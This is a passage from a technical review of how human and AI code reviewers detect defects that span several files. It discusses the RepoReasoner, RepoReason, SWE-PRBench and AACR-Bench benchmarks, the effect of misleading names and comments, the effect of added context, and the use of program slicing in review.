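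The second hypothesis, that reviewers find less in larger changes, had much stronger support. In the small change, 76 percent of reviewers spotted the swapped values. In a large change that contained two mistakes of the same type, between 32 and 40 percent spotted each one. The small change always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to the drop, although reviewers did about as well on these mistakes in their third review as in their second. If overloaded memory caused the drop, it should have been largest among people with low memory scores, but Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign of this. Reviewers may have put less effort into each line of a long change.

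Over all three reviews, participants found on average 2.1 of the six delocalized defects (35 percent) and 6.3 of the other 16 (about 40 percent), a comparison the paper does not emphasize. This gap is much smaller than the one in the library experiment. The people, programs and defects all differed between the two studies, so the contrast proves nothing, but it is consistent with the idea that scattered defects are hard mostly because readers don't look up the distant evidence, and less because they can't put it together.

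### Does it help to show related code together?

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli point out in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* that review tools usually list changed files alphabetically and leave reviewers to work out the connections. They proposed that tools place related pieces next to each other and show information before the reviewer needs it. This ought to help if distance on the screen is part of the problem.

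The 2019 experiment tested the idea by giving each person two large changes, one in a better order and one in a worse order. The results were inconclusive. When the tool kept each file's changes together, reviewers found a median of 8.7 defects an hour in the better order and 5.5 in the worse one, but only 18 people made that comparison and the difference could be chance. When the tool could mix pieces from different files, the better order had the higher median but the worse order had the higher mean. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants. Thirty-seven people dropped out during the two large reviews, 23 of them while reviewing a change in a worse order. If the most confused reviewers gave up, the results would understate the harm of a worse order.

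The evidence is firmer for a simpler effect, that of file order. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) describes an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which reviewers were less likely to notice a bug when its file appeared lower in the list. Reviewers may therefore miss a defect that spans a file near the top and a file near the bottom, even if they have excellent memories.

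### Comparing a model's misses with human ones

People also miss scattered defects, so a model that misses them doesn't necessarily have a weakness specific to models. To show such a weakness, researchers would need to have people and models review the same bugs with the same access to the code, and find that the models' detection rates fell more than the people's as the evidence moved further away. Comparing detection rates from separate studies can't show this. The 35 percent rate in the jEdit experiment is for mistakes planted in an unfamiliar program, at a density that led one participant to say, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". It isn't a valid human baseline for a model's recall on natural bugs, such as the 1,800 past ones in the benchmark CRBugBench.

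People and language models may also miss these defects for different reasons. Even in people, working memory explains only a small part of the result. A language model that receives a 490-line change has all of it in its input and can draw on any line while it writes its review, so the strain of holding letters in mind while doing sums has no obvious counterpart. The model can still read both the call with the swapped values and the method's definition without connecting them. Better searching would not fix that failure. Researchers can test for it directly by giving a model all the relevant code and asking what happens when the code runs.

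## RepoReasoner and related tests: can models follow logic across a repository?

A model reviewing code can miss a scattered bug either because it never checks how two pieces of code interact, or because it checks and gets the interaction wrong. Code comprehension tests tell the model what to work out, so a wrong answer usually means it failed to follow the code. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven language models could predict what would happen when code from several files of real programs ran. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, answered 69 percent of the questions correctly.

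### Filling in a hidden value

Software projects usually include tests, short functions that run part of the program and compare the result with the value the programmer expects. Wang and colleagues hid the expected value and had the models fill it in. One of their examples comes from climlab, a library for climate modelling:

```python
state = climlab.surface_state(T0=initialT0, num_lat=90, num_lon=180)
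assert state.Ts.shape == ____
```

The answer is `(90, 180, 1)`. The 90 and 180 appear in the test, but to know there is a third dimension of size 1, a model has to follow the call through the grid-building functions in other files.

Wang and colleagues began with 100 Python projects, mostly scientific. A tool driven by GPT-4 tried to install each project and run its tests while a tracer recorded which functions called which. Only 15 projects passed all their tests and produced usable traces, and 14 of them supplied the final 858 questions. The answers come from running the code, so nobody has to judge what is correct. The researchers also read a random sample of 100 questions to confirm that each required knowledge of the wider repository.

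In the most favourable condition, the model received only files that the test runs. A second version of this condition gave the test new inputs and therefore a new answer, which a model could not have memorized from public code. In a more realistic condition, the model received files selected by BM25, a standard method of ranking documents by shared words. The table gives the percentage of original or rewritten questions that each model answered correctly at the first attempt.

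| Model | Relevant files only | Relevant files, new inputs | Files chosen by BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 66.6 | 58.8 | 54.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.4 | 58.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7 | 56.3 | 50.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9 | 45.9 | 40.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8 | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8 | 43.8 | 34.1 |

The models' scores fell by 8.5 to 14.8 points when BM25 chose the files, though an agent might recover some of that loss by searching again. Scores fell by 3.0 to 8.8 points on the new inputs, and Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to memorization. But the tool that wrote the new inputs was also meant to make the tests more complex and cover edge cases, so some of the new questions may have been harder.

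The larger problem is that the benchmark has no questions a model could answer from a single file, so it can't show how much of the 31 percent failure rate comes from scattering the logic. *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison, because it tested whether models could predict the output of short, self-contained programs. DeepSeek-R1 got 95.4 percent right on one collection and 99.8 percent on another, far more than on RepoReasoner.

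But those programs were also simpler, and complexity alone can produce a gap of this size. In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) tested an older model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, on 300 functions that each contained everything needed to predict the result. It got 93.5 percent right on the simplest group and 52.8 percent on the most complex. The complex functions mostly came from different and more demanding collections, so this drop may not be due to complexity alone either. Someone could settle this by copying all the functions behind a RepoReasoner question into one file, without changing what they do, and asking the question again.

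The scoring is somewhat noisy. Wang and colleagues examined 200 failures and found that wrong values accounted for 50.0 to 82.9 percent, depending on the model. Many of the others were formatting errors. One model worked out that a function returns the text "abc" but left off the quotation marks, so the exact-match rule marked it wrong. The rule can also be too lenient. Where the original test compared a result with a variable called `expected`, the rule accepted the word `expected` as an answer, which a model could guess without following any code.

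### Listing the files that run

The second task in RepoReasoner is closer to deciding what a change might affect. In each of its 169 questions, the model receives a test and a pool of source files and has to list, in order, the files that the test runs. In the harder versions, half or three quarters of the pool consists of irrelevant files from the same project.

Most of the larger models missed many of the files in the chain, though they listed few wrong ones. With no irrelevant files in the pool, 95 percent of the files DeepSeek-R1 named were correct, but it named only 36 percent of the chain. Gemini-2.5-Flash did best, naming 56 percent, and reproduced the full sequence in 21 percent of cases. When irrelevant files filled three quarters of the pool, DeepSeek-R1 still named 34 percent of the chain. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models identify the files a test imports directly but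 fail to trace the calls any further.

This result is hard to interpret. If every file in the pool belongs to the chain, a model can find them all by copying the list. The paper describes the pool as containing the whole chain in one place and a subset in another, within a limit of 20,000 tokens. If some of the chain's files didn't fit, no model could have been expected to name them, and the low figures are partly due to their absence.

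### Small errors over a long chain

Even a model that is good at following individual calls may often fail to follow a long series of them. Suppose a reviewer has to trace the timeout through five calls, from the settings file to the line that stops the job, and gets each call right with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

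With ten calls it is about 0.60.

Real errors probably aren't independent, because one cause can affect several links. A misleading variable name, for example, may cause errors everywhere the variable appears. Suppose the model gets every link wrong in 5 percent of programs and every link right in the rest. Its accuracy on each link is 95 percent, and it also completes 95 percent of the chains. At worst, five links with a 5 percent error rate can spoil 25 percent of chains, so the success rate must be between 75 and 95 percent. Independent errors give a rate near the bottom of that range.

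The assumption that all links are equally easy is just as doubtful. If a model has a 0.99 chance of correctly following each of four ordinary calls, and a 0.60 chance of following a fifth whose destination depends on dynamic binding, it completes about 58 percent of the chains. Nearly all of its failures occur at the fifth call, so a reviewer would gain more from checking that call than from rereading the whole chain.

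RepoReasoner offers some evidence that errors cluster, although it concerns repeated attempts, not successive links. DeepSeek-R1 failed 30.9 percent of the questions on the first attempt. If every question had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have failed all five attempts on only 0.3 percent of them, but it did so on 19.7 percent. Some questions were consistently too hard for it, so asking the same model to review the same code several times may help less than the first-attempt failure rate suggests.

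### From LongCodeU to newer models

An earlier benchmark, *LONGCODEU* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), tested nine GPT-4o-era models on eight tasks, with about 500 examples of each. The code came from 116 Python repositories created after June 2024, and the inputs were up to 128,000 tokens long. The researchers concluded that performance dropped dramatically beyond 32,000 tokens and that models found relations between functions hardest to understand.

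The detailed results are more mixed, even among these older models. In the task most relevant to scattered logic, the model had to find all the functions that a given function calls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 68.1 on inputs below 8,000 tokens to 10.0 on the longest ones, while GPT-4o's rose from 65.4 to 74.6.

The claim about relations between functions also needs care. GPT-4o scored 87.9 when it had to find where a variable changes within one function and 71.6 when it had to find the functions that another one calls. But the second score also depended on how accurately the model reproduced the code of the functions it found, so the two scores don't measure quite the same thing. The category also included finding functions that resemble each other. GPT-4o scored 44.5 on that task, but the answer key was the five closest matches according to another AI model, so the score is little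 evidence of whether GPT-4o can trace a program.

For newer models, the best evidence comes from a benchmark with a confusingly similar name, RepoReason. Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, also hid the expected values in tests, but their models worked as agents that could search the repository and open files. The agents could not run the code. The 2,492 questions came from seven Python projects, the largest with more than 775,000 lines, and the researchers changed the inputs to make memorized answers useless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 67.0 percent correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 56.9 percent. On the questions labelled hard, they managed 47.4 and 30.9 percent. (GPT-5.2 had assigned the difficulty labels itself.)

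These scores look similar to those in RepoReasoner, but that doesn't show that models stopped improving, because the newer agents had to find the relevant code themselves and the questions were different. Neither benchmark includes the leading models of late 2026, so current models probably have lower error rates.

Li, Su and Lyu went further than Wang and colleagues in asking what made a question hard. For each question, they measured how much code contributed to the answer, how many steps the program executed and how many separate inputs the answer depended on. Accuracy fell as each of the three rose. When they tested each measure while controlling for the other two, only the number of inputs still correlated with accuracy to a statistically significant degree. For questions with more than 20 inputs, most models other than Claude got fewer than 40 percent right.

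One failure involved NetworkX, a library for working with networks. The question concerned paths of at most two steps. The agent reconstructed the network and listed the paths through it correctly, but it did not apply the limit and included paths of three and four steps. It had already found the relevant code, so better searching would not have prevented the error.

The correlation, −0.127 after the adjustment, is weak and accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in whether answers were right. The number of inputs also doesn't indicate how far apart they are, since a function can combine 20 values from the same file. RepoReason therefore supports the idea that models lose track when they have to combine many facts, but it provides less evidence about facts that are far apart.

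### Code in the middle of a long input

Distance might matter simply because of where the code falls in the model's input. In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave language models several documents and a question about them, and found that the models used information at the beginning or end of the input better than information in the middle, which became known as the "lost in the middle" effect. If the effect applied to code, a model could overlook the scheduler's line because other files came before and after it.

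The problem has largely gone for plain retrieval. According to *TimeStampEval* (2025), GPT-4.1 could find a planted fact anywhere in a million-token input. Reasoning about material in the middle has proved harder. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school-level maths problem in the middle or at the end of a long input and filled the rest with other text. When the filler was other maths problems with worked solutions, moving the target problem from the end to the middle of a 64,000-token input lowered the accuracy of Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash by 88 points, to 8 percent. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points. Three other recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, stayed within six points of their accuracy with the problem at the end.

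All four recent models lost between 16 and 56 points of accuracy when the filler was maths problems without solutions, even though some inputs were only 8,000 tokens long. Each condition had only 50 questions, but drops this large are hard to attribute to chance. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the target at the end brought every model back to within four points of its normal accuracy.

The models may have had trouble keeping the target separate from the problems around it. Among the five older models, 76 percent of the wrong answers for targets in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. A repository can contain many similar functions, so models could conceivably make a similar mistake in code, but Zhang, Huang and colleagues did not test code. They also moved the question itself, while in code review the instructions normally stay in one place and only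 the evidence moves.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the effect to the kinds of retrieval that training rewards, while *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it from the structure that transformers, the networks behind these models, have before any training. The size of the effect also varies with the model, task and input length, according to the survey of earlier work in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026). An agent may avoid part of the problem because when it opens `scheduler.py`, the file's contents are added to the end of its input, which is the favourable position.

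### Finding code by its keywords

A model can also find the code responsible for a reported bug without following the logic, if the report names the location. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization*, examined SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports widely used to test models. More than half of the reports named the file, class or function that needed fixing, so a plain text search could have found it.

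Xu and colleagues then wrote 25 queries that describe code only by its structure and adapted them to nine projects, for 225 queries in total. One query asks for all functions with more than 15 parameters, except those that set up new objects. In the astronomy library Astropy, the correct answer is two functions, with 19 and 17 parameters.

The existing search tools did badly on the structural queries. LocAgent, an agent that explores a map of the repository, had found all the right functions within its top five suggestions for 73.4 percent of the SWE-bench Lite reports with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the same model, it found all the right functions for 11.7 percent of the structural queries and at least one for 40.8 percent. The 62-point drop can't be attributed to missing keywords alone, because the queries were new, not the same bug reports with the names removed. The SWE-bench Lite reports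 also averaged only 1.15 locations to find, and finding every correct answer is harder when a query has many.

Xu and colleagues propose a system, LogicLoc, whose results suggest that the search method was as much of a problem as the model. LogicLoc converts the repository into a database of facts, such as which function calls which and how many parameters each one has. The model then writes a formal query, and a separate program works out the answer. Again using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LogicLoc found at least one correct function for 88.8 percent of the queries. When the researchers altered some queries so that nothing in the code matched, LogicLoc reported this in more than 70 percent of cases. The other tools kept suggesting locations, which in a code review would mean false alarms about sound code.

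Searching by name is still a sensible way to review, and it works for the timeout bug because both files use the name `job_timeout`. It would fail if the scheduler received the value through a general settings object and called it `limit`. The agent would then have to trace the value through the code or use a tool that can.

### Trusting names and comments

Once a model has found the code, names and comments can also influence how it interprets what the code does. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) call excessive reliance on names "lexical superstition". They renamed the variables and functions in 600 code samples without changing how the code worked. One version used neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`. Another used names from an unrelated program, so a sorting function might have names from an email client.

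In one test, the model chose between two descriptions, one of the actual code and one of the program that had supplied the borrowed names. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99.0 percent of the time with the original names and did just as well with placeholders, but fell to 76.1 percent with the borrowed names. GPT-3.5 fell from 92.8 to 52.4 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4o-mini could usually recognize the right description without helpful names, so the borrowed names must have led it to disregard evidence it could use.

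Renaming variables had almost no effect when nearby code made the answer clear. Shen and colleagues picked 317 variables whose type, such as number or list, was clear from the nearby code. Giving the variable a neutral or misleading name changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Misleading names may therefore cause the most errors when the code that would correct the misreading is elsewhere, as it was for the programmer who misread the change counter in the Yale study. The models were old, and the comparison is only suggestive because the researchers changed one name at a time here but many in the main tests.

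Lam and colleagues tested comments as well as names. They took 1,279 questions about the inputs or outputs of short programs and altered the programs without changing their results. Across 17 models that answered without writing out their reasoning, false comments lowered accuracy in predicting outputs by an average of 13.5 points, and plausible but wrong hints about the result lowered it by 11.1. Replacing names with placeholders lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on programs people wrote for coding exercises, but by only 2.4 on a set of artificial programs, whose functions already had uninformative names.

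The average hides large differences between models and ways of answering. These results are all for the coding exercises:

| Model and way of answering | Change to the program | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, immediate answer | Placeholders for names | 67.8% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, immediate answer | False comments | 67.8% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | False comments | 92.1% | 70.2% |
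| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | Wrong hints | 92.1% | 90.0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | Wrong hints | 100% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Wrong hints | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Working step by step generally helped, but more reasoning was not always better. With wrong hints, o3-mini lost 28.4 points at its high reasoning setting and 19.6 at its low one. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, lost only about one point, but on four questions it got stuck in a loop of questioning its own work. In one, it computed the correct answer, then kept rechecking it against the false hint and ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

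Telling DeepSeek-V3 to disregard comments raised its step-by-step accuracy with false comments from 70.2 to 82.1 percent, still ten points below its score on the clean code. Reviewers also can't safely ignore comments altogether. In the timeout example, the reader learns from the comments on the changed line that the units have changed.

Comments that contradict the code a few lines away are a crude test, because a comment in review is more likely to be out of date or, like the description of the change counter, true but incomplete. The model in Lam and colleagues' experiment also had everything needed to show that the comment was wrong. When the contradicting code is in another file, a model has to check the comment against that file before anything suggests the comment is wrong, and agents reviewing the real bugs in CRBugBench sometimes don't.

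### Following code and reviewing it

An agent that can run code can easily answer the questions in RepoReasoner and RepoReason by running the test and printing the hidden value. An agent that scores low on these benchmarks without running code may therefore still review code well if it can get the program to run, which isn't guaranteed. When Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, 85 of the 100 projects dropped out at the stage where an automated tool had to install them, pass their tests and trace the calls. The tool was old and limited to 15 interactions per project, so current agents should do better. But a reviewer may still meet code that needs a customer's database or a special machine to run.

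Reviewers also often don't need an exact answer. A model can catch the timeout bug by noticing that one file uses milliseconds and the other uses seconds, without calculating that the scheduler will wait 30,000 seconds. A model that would get the hidden value wrong because of an arithmetic mistake could still report the bug.

In another respect, review is harder than any of these tests. A RepoReasoner question identifies the value that matters and, in the best condition, includes the relevant files, while a diff does neither. (SWE-PRBench and AACR-Bench test whether adding the files helps a reviewer.) Running the existing tests may not make up for this, since they check only what their authors thought of. If none of them starts a job that outlasts its limit, they will all pass despite the timeout bug. The agent would have to write that test itself, and it has little reason to unless it already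 suspects that something depends on the units.

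## SWE-PRBench and AACR-Bench: does more context help a model reviewer?

Adding code from other files mostly didn't help model reviewers in two 2026 benchmarks, even though a model that receives only the diff cannot confirm the timeout bug. All eight models in SWE-PRBench scored lower when they received surrounding code as well as the diff, and the paper advises developers to give reviewers only the diff. In AACR-Bench, snippets of similar code made almost no difference. But neither benchmark ensured that the added code contained the evidence for the defect, and researchers who chose the code more carefully had better results.

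### SWE-PRBench: lower scores with more code

Kumar took 350 pull requests from 65 open-source projects and used the human reviewers' comments as the answer key. Eight models then reviewed a sample of 100. In 40 of these, the issue was visible in the changed lines. In another 40 it depended on unchanged code in the same file, and in the remaining 20 it involved other files that import the changed ones or rely on them. (Kumar's way of sorting them probably put some in the wrong group.)

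An LLM judge, GPT-5.2, labeled each of the models' comments confirmed if it matched a human comment, plausible if it was correct but matched none, and fabricated if it was false or referred to code the model had not received.

With only the diff and a short summary, the models detected between 21.0 percent (GPT-4o-mini) and 31.2 percent (DeepSeek V3) of the issues that people had raised. To compare the three settings, Kumar used a composite score that rewards recall and precision and deducts points for fabricated or repetitive comments. These are the scores for three of the models:

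| Model | Where the issue lies | Diff and summary | With surrounding code | With test outlines too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Changed lines | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same file | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Other files | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Changed lines | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Same file | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Other files | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
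| GPT-4o-mini | Changed lines | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Same file | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Other files | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Sonnet's score on issues in the same file fell by more than half, even though surrounding code should have helped most with those issues. This drop accounts for nearly all of Sonnet's overall decline at that step.

### Is attention the problem?

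Kumar blames attention dilution. Attention is the calculation a language model uses to weight each input token's influence on what it writes next. The weights add up to one, so extra tokens can draw weight away from the lines that matter.

Kumar argues by elimination that models can't keep their attention on the changed lines once unchanged lines appear beside them. He rules out input length because the settings range only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, and poor selection because a program chose the added code by finding the functions around each change and following imports. Kumar cites the "lost in the middle" research in support, although those experiments used much longer inputs.

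The argument is weak where it rules out poor selection of context. Following imports can lead to the right file, but Kumar's program allowed only 100 to 300 tokens for related files, or perhaps 12 to 40 lines. The setting with the most context then added test outlines (function names and assertions) but no further code from dependent files. If the input seldom included the lines needed to spot a cross-file issue, we would expect scores on those issues to start low and barely change, as they did.

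Even the diff was incomplete, because the program included at most four changed files and 800 to 1,200 tokens of diff, while the median pull request in the dataset changes six files and adds 158 lines. A model had no fair chance of finding an issue in a file the program left out, so the detection rates of 21 to 31 percent probably understate what these models could do with the whole diff.

The token counts are also puzzling. Kumar allotted 400 to 800 tokens to code from the changed files, but adding it raised the total by only 200. Either much of the allotment went unused or something else shrank to make room. If the diff shrank, the models may have done worse because they received less of the change.

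Another possible cause is that the surrounding code came from the version before the change. A model given an old function alongside a diff that rewrites it may report a problem the diff already fixes. Kumar suggests explicitly marking changed and unchanged lines, which would help prevent this error whether or not attention is the cause.

A lower composite score doesn't necessarily mean a model found fewer issues, either. The score weights recall at 0.40, precision at 0.25 and the share of fabricated comments at −0.25. Suppose Sonnet's recall on same-file issues had stayed the same while its precision fell by 20 points and its share of fabricated comments rose by 28. Its score would have dropped by 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.12, the entire observed drop. Kumar also asked for about four to six issues per pull request, so a model that used two of them on the surrounding code would have had fewer left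 for the change, even if both comments were correct.

Kumar says that all eight models declined at every step, but two improved when they received test outlines. Mistral Large 3 rose from 0.125 to 0.135, and Mistral Small from 0.080 to 0.091. All eight did decline at the first step, when Kumar added surrounding code. That is unlikely to be chance, but all the models received the same inputs, so a flaw in how the program built those inputs would have affected every model.

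Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest models, had the largest initial drop. Age therefore doesn't explain the result, although several of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were already old in March 2026.

### AACR-Bench: similar code is often the wrong code

Zhang and colleagues used a broader set of 200 pull requests from 50 popular projects in ten programming languages. Five models reviewed the changes under four conditions, always with the pull request's title and description. In the first condition, they received nothing else. In two others, they also received three snippets from the repository, chosen either by BM25, which matches words, or by embeddings, which represent code as lists of numbers so that a program can find pieces with similar content. In the last, the models worked as agents and searched the repository themselves.

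The snippets hardly changed the share of known issues that each model found:

| Model | No added code | BM25 snippets | Embedding snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.1% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.5% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.6% | 27.4% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 27.4% | 26.2% | 24.3% |

The paper reports much larger effects, apparently because its BM25 results are in the wrong rows. It says BM25 snippets cut Claude's F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by 31 percent and greatly improved DeepSeek's. But the paper also breaks down recall by the kind of context each issue requires, and Claude's figures there average to 43.6 percent, the number printed beside GPT-5.2 in the BM25 results. The other four models' results are displaced in the same way. With each result matched to its model, as in the table above,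 BM25 changed no model's F1 by more than 0.7 points, and Claude's rose from 14.5 to 14.6.

The snippets should have helped most with the 233 issues that engineers labelled as requiring context from the wider repository. Claude found 90 of these without any added code, 90 with BM25 and 95 with embeddings. In the same three conditions, GPT-5.2 found 100, 94 and 97, and DeepSeek found 86, 80 and 77.

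The likely reason is that the code most similar to a change is often not the most relevant. In the timeout example, the code most similar to the changed function is probably another function that reads a number from the settings, such as one for a connection timeout. The scheduler's line adds a value to a clock and shares little with the change except the name `job_timeout`, so it might not rank in the top three.

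It may seem odd that models found so many of these issues without the repository. But Zhang and colleagues counted the title and description as repository context, and every model had those. A model can also guess correctly that a change will cause trouble elsewhere. (Models had also proposed most of the issues in the answer key, which raises separate problems.)

Without added code, all five models found diff-visible issues more often than repository-level ones, by margins ranging from 2 points for DeepSeek to 16 for Qwen. This gap doesn't yet show that the models have a blind spot, because they lacked the evidence needed to find the repository-level issues. The results with snippets don't show whether they have one, since nobody knows how often the snippets contained that evidence.

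### Context that repairs some answers and breaks others

Recall can stay the same even when added context changes which issues a model finds. For example, three snippets might help it find ten more issues but make it miss ten it would otherwise have found. Neither benchmark's totals show how often this happened, but a study of code completion does.

Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, asked models to write the next line of a program. Each model tried once with only the earlier code in the same file and once with code from other files as well. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original line exactly. On 3,000 Java examples, the extra code raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's correct answers from 844 to 1,052. The model correctly completed 307 lines it had missed without the extra code,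 but failed on 99 it had gotten right.

Weaker models lost more of their correct answers when given the extra code. CodeLlama-7B gained 227 Java answers but lost 143, almost half of the 290 it had got right from the file alone. These models are old and fairly small. After Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to complete lines using code from other files, its lost Java answers fell from 128 to 58 and its gained answers rose from 301 to 701. The training also improved the model's general completion skills, so not all of this comes from better handling of context. Still, the results suggest that the problem isn't a fixed limit on how well a model can use extra code.

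Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, studied a task closer to review. They had GPT-5-mini write fixes for 500 real bug reports and varied the code that accompanied each report. The input nearly always included the files the original developer had changed. In some settings the researchers added files linked to these by imports, and in others files a model had picked as relevant.

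| Files in the input | Average number of files | Average tokens | Bugs fixed, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Files the developer changed | 1.25 | 12,131 | 281 |
| Plus files linked by imports | 18.12 | 96,237 | 297 |
| Plus files picked by a model | 8.54 | 58,273 | 303 |

GPT-5-mini had only one attempt at each bug, so the gap of six between the last two rows could be chance. But the researchers repeated the comparison with 20 combinations of further hints, such as which functions or lines to look at. The model-picked files, though fewer, did better than the import-based set in 17 of the 20 combinations and better than the changed files alone in 19.

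Extra context still did harm in many cases. In 61 of the researchers' 177 comparisons between settings, the setting they had expected to do better, often the one with more context, did worse. One bug made SymPy, a mathematics library, compute the distance between the points (2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) as 1 because it ignored the third coordinate. With a narrow set of hints, GPT-5-mini treated the missing coordinate as zero and got the correct answer, √5. When the prompt also pointed to related geometry code, including separate classes for two- and three-dimensional points, the model treated mixing dimensions as a mistake and made the program raise an error.

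By contrast, related files helped GPT-5-mini fix a bug in the web framework Django. A function wrongly rejected fields that the project had declared unique by a newer method. Given only the file to be changed, the model wrote its own makeshift check, which was wrong. When the input also included the related files, which contained Django's own list of uniqueness rules, it wrote a correct fix.

Sepidband and colleagues' results count against the idea that a few hundred extra tokens are enough to overwhelm a model, since GPT-5-mini improved with about 46,000 more. But their task was easier than code review. The bug report described what was wrong, whereas a reviewer has to discover whether there is a bug at all. The prompt also clearly separated the files to edit from the background material. The model that picked the related files was also given the location of the developer's fix. A reviewer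 similarly knows where the change is, but not which of its lines might contain a bug.

### Program slicing on the timeout example

Program slicing selects code by what depends on what, and so avoids relying on resemblance. *CausalRepair* (2026) credits the formal definition to Mark Weiser. A slicer starts from a point of interest, called the slicing criterion, and leaves out the parts of the program that have no bearing on it. Suppose the scheduler contains this function:

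```python
# scheduler.py
def supervise(job):
    log.info("Watching job %s", job.id)
    deadline = time.time() + job_timeout()
    while job.running():
        if time.time() > deadline:
            job.stop()
```

A reviewer wants to know what the changed line could affect, so the slicer works forward from it:

1. It starts with the changed line in `settings.py`, which returns the timeout multiplied by 1,000.
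2. It looks for code that receives the returned value and finds the line that sets `deadline`.
3. It looks for code that uses `deadline` and finds the `if` statement.
4. It looks for code whose execution depends on that `if` statement and finds `job.stop()`.

A cautious slicer would also keep the `while` line, because stopping the job affects whether the loop continues. It would drop the logging line and other unrelated code in both files. The model would then receive a few lines, including one that returns milliseconds and another that adds the result to a clock that counts seconds.

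Slicing can also go backward, which is useful when someone already knows where a problem appears. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026) describes the procedure. The slicer keeps a list of lines to examine, starting with the criterion. For each line, it adds the lines that supply its values and the conditions that decide whether it runs, until it finds nothing new. Starting from `job.stop()`, it would reach the `if` statement, then the line that sets `deadline`, and finally the changed line in `settings.py`.

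This works only if the slicer crosses from one function to another. A slicer that stayed inside `job_timeout` would end at the `return` statement and never reach the scheduler. *TypePro* (2026), which describes a tool for inferring variable types, attributes the limited success of earlier tools to their trouble with links between functions.

Slicing also requires deciding how far to follow dependencies, because in a large program almost everything may eventually depend on a central setting. *VulnSAGE* (2026) describes a system for checking security warnings that starts with a small slice. If the system has only the reported line to work from, the slice extends at most three steps from it. The model can then request more code if questions remain. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), different kinds of warnings from code-analysis tools need different slices, and for some a few neighbouring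 lines are enough.

Slicing can miss a dependency that runs through a database, where one part of the program writes a value and another reads it without any direct link in the code. A slice also won't include a promise to customers that units won't change.

### An industrial reviewer that slices first

Lu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (ICML 2025), tested slices in a reviewer for a company whose short-video service has nearly 400 million daily users. They used the company's fault reports to find C++ changes that had introduced faults, each of which had cost the company money, and checked whether the reviewer would have caught them. The published percentages imply about 45 cases.

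The reviewer ran on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024. Its first stage produced many comments, and later stages merged them, ranked them and removed those that looked trivial or mistaken. The researchers compared four ways of supplying code:

| Code in the input | Bugs found before filtering | Bugs found after all filters | False alarms after all filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diff | 23.7% | 11.1% | 90.1% |
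| The whole function around the change | 31.9% | 11.1% | 89.5% |
| A slice that follows variables the function sets | 37.0% | 20.0% | 75.4% |
| A slice that also follows values it reads, with outlines of the functions it calls | 39.3% | 20.0% | 78.0% |

The model found more bugs with slices than with the whole function, which suggests that picking out the relevant lines helped. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference between 11.1 and 20.0 percent after filtering is about five bugs versus nine. Before filtering, more than 94 percent of the comments were false alarms, whichever method supplied the code.

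Lu and colleagues suggest that the larger slice did worse than the smaller one because the longer input distracted the model. The table gives little support for this, since the model found slightly more bugs with the larger slice before filtering and the same number afterwards. Their more useful observation is that with almost every method, the model found some bugs that it missed with the others. This fits the completion and repair results, where extra code helped in some cases and hurt in others, and it suggests that a reviewer could find more bugs by examining the same change with different selections of code.

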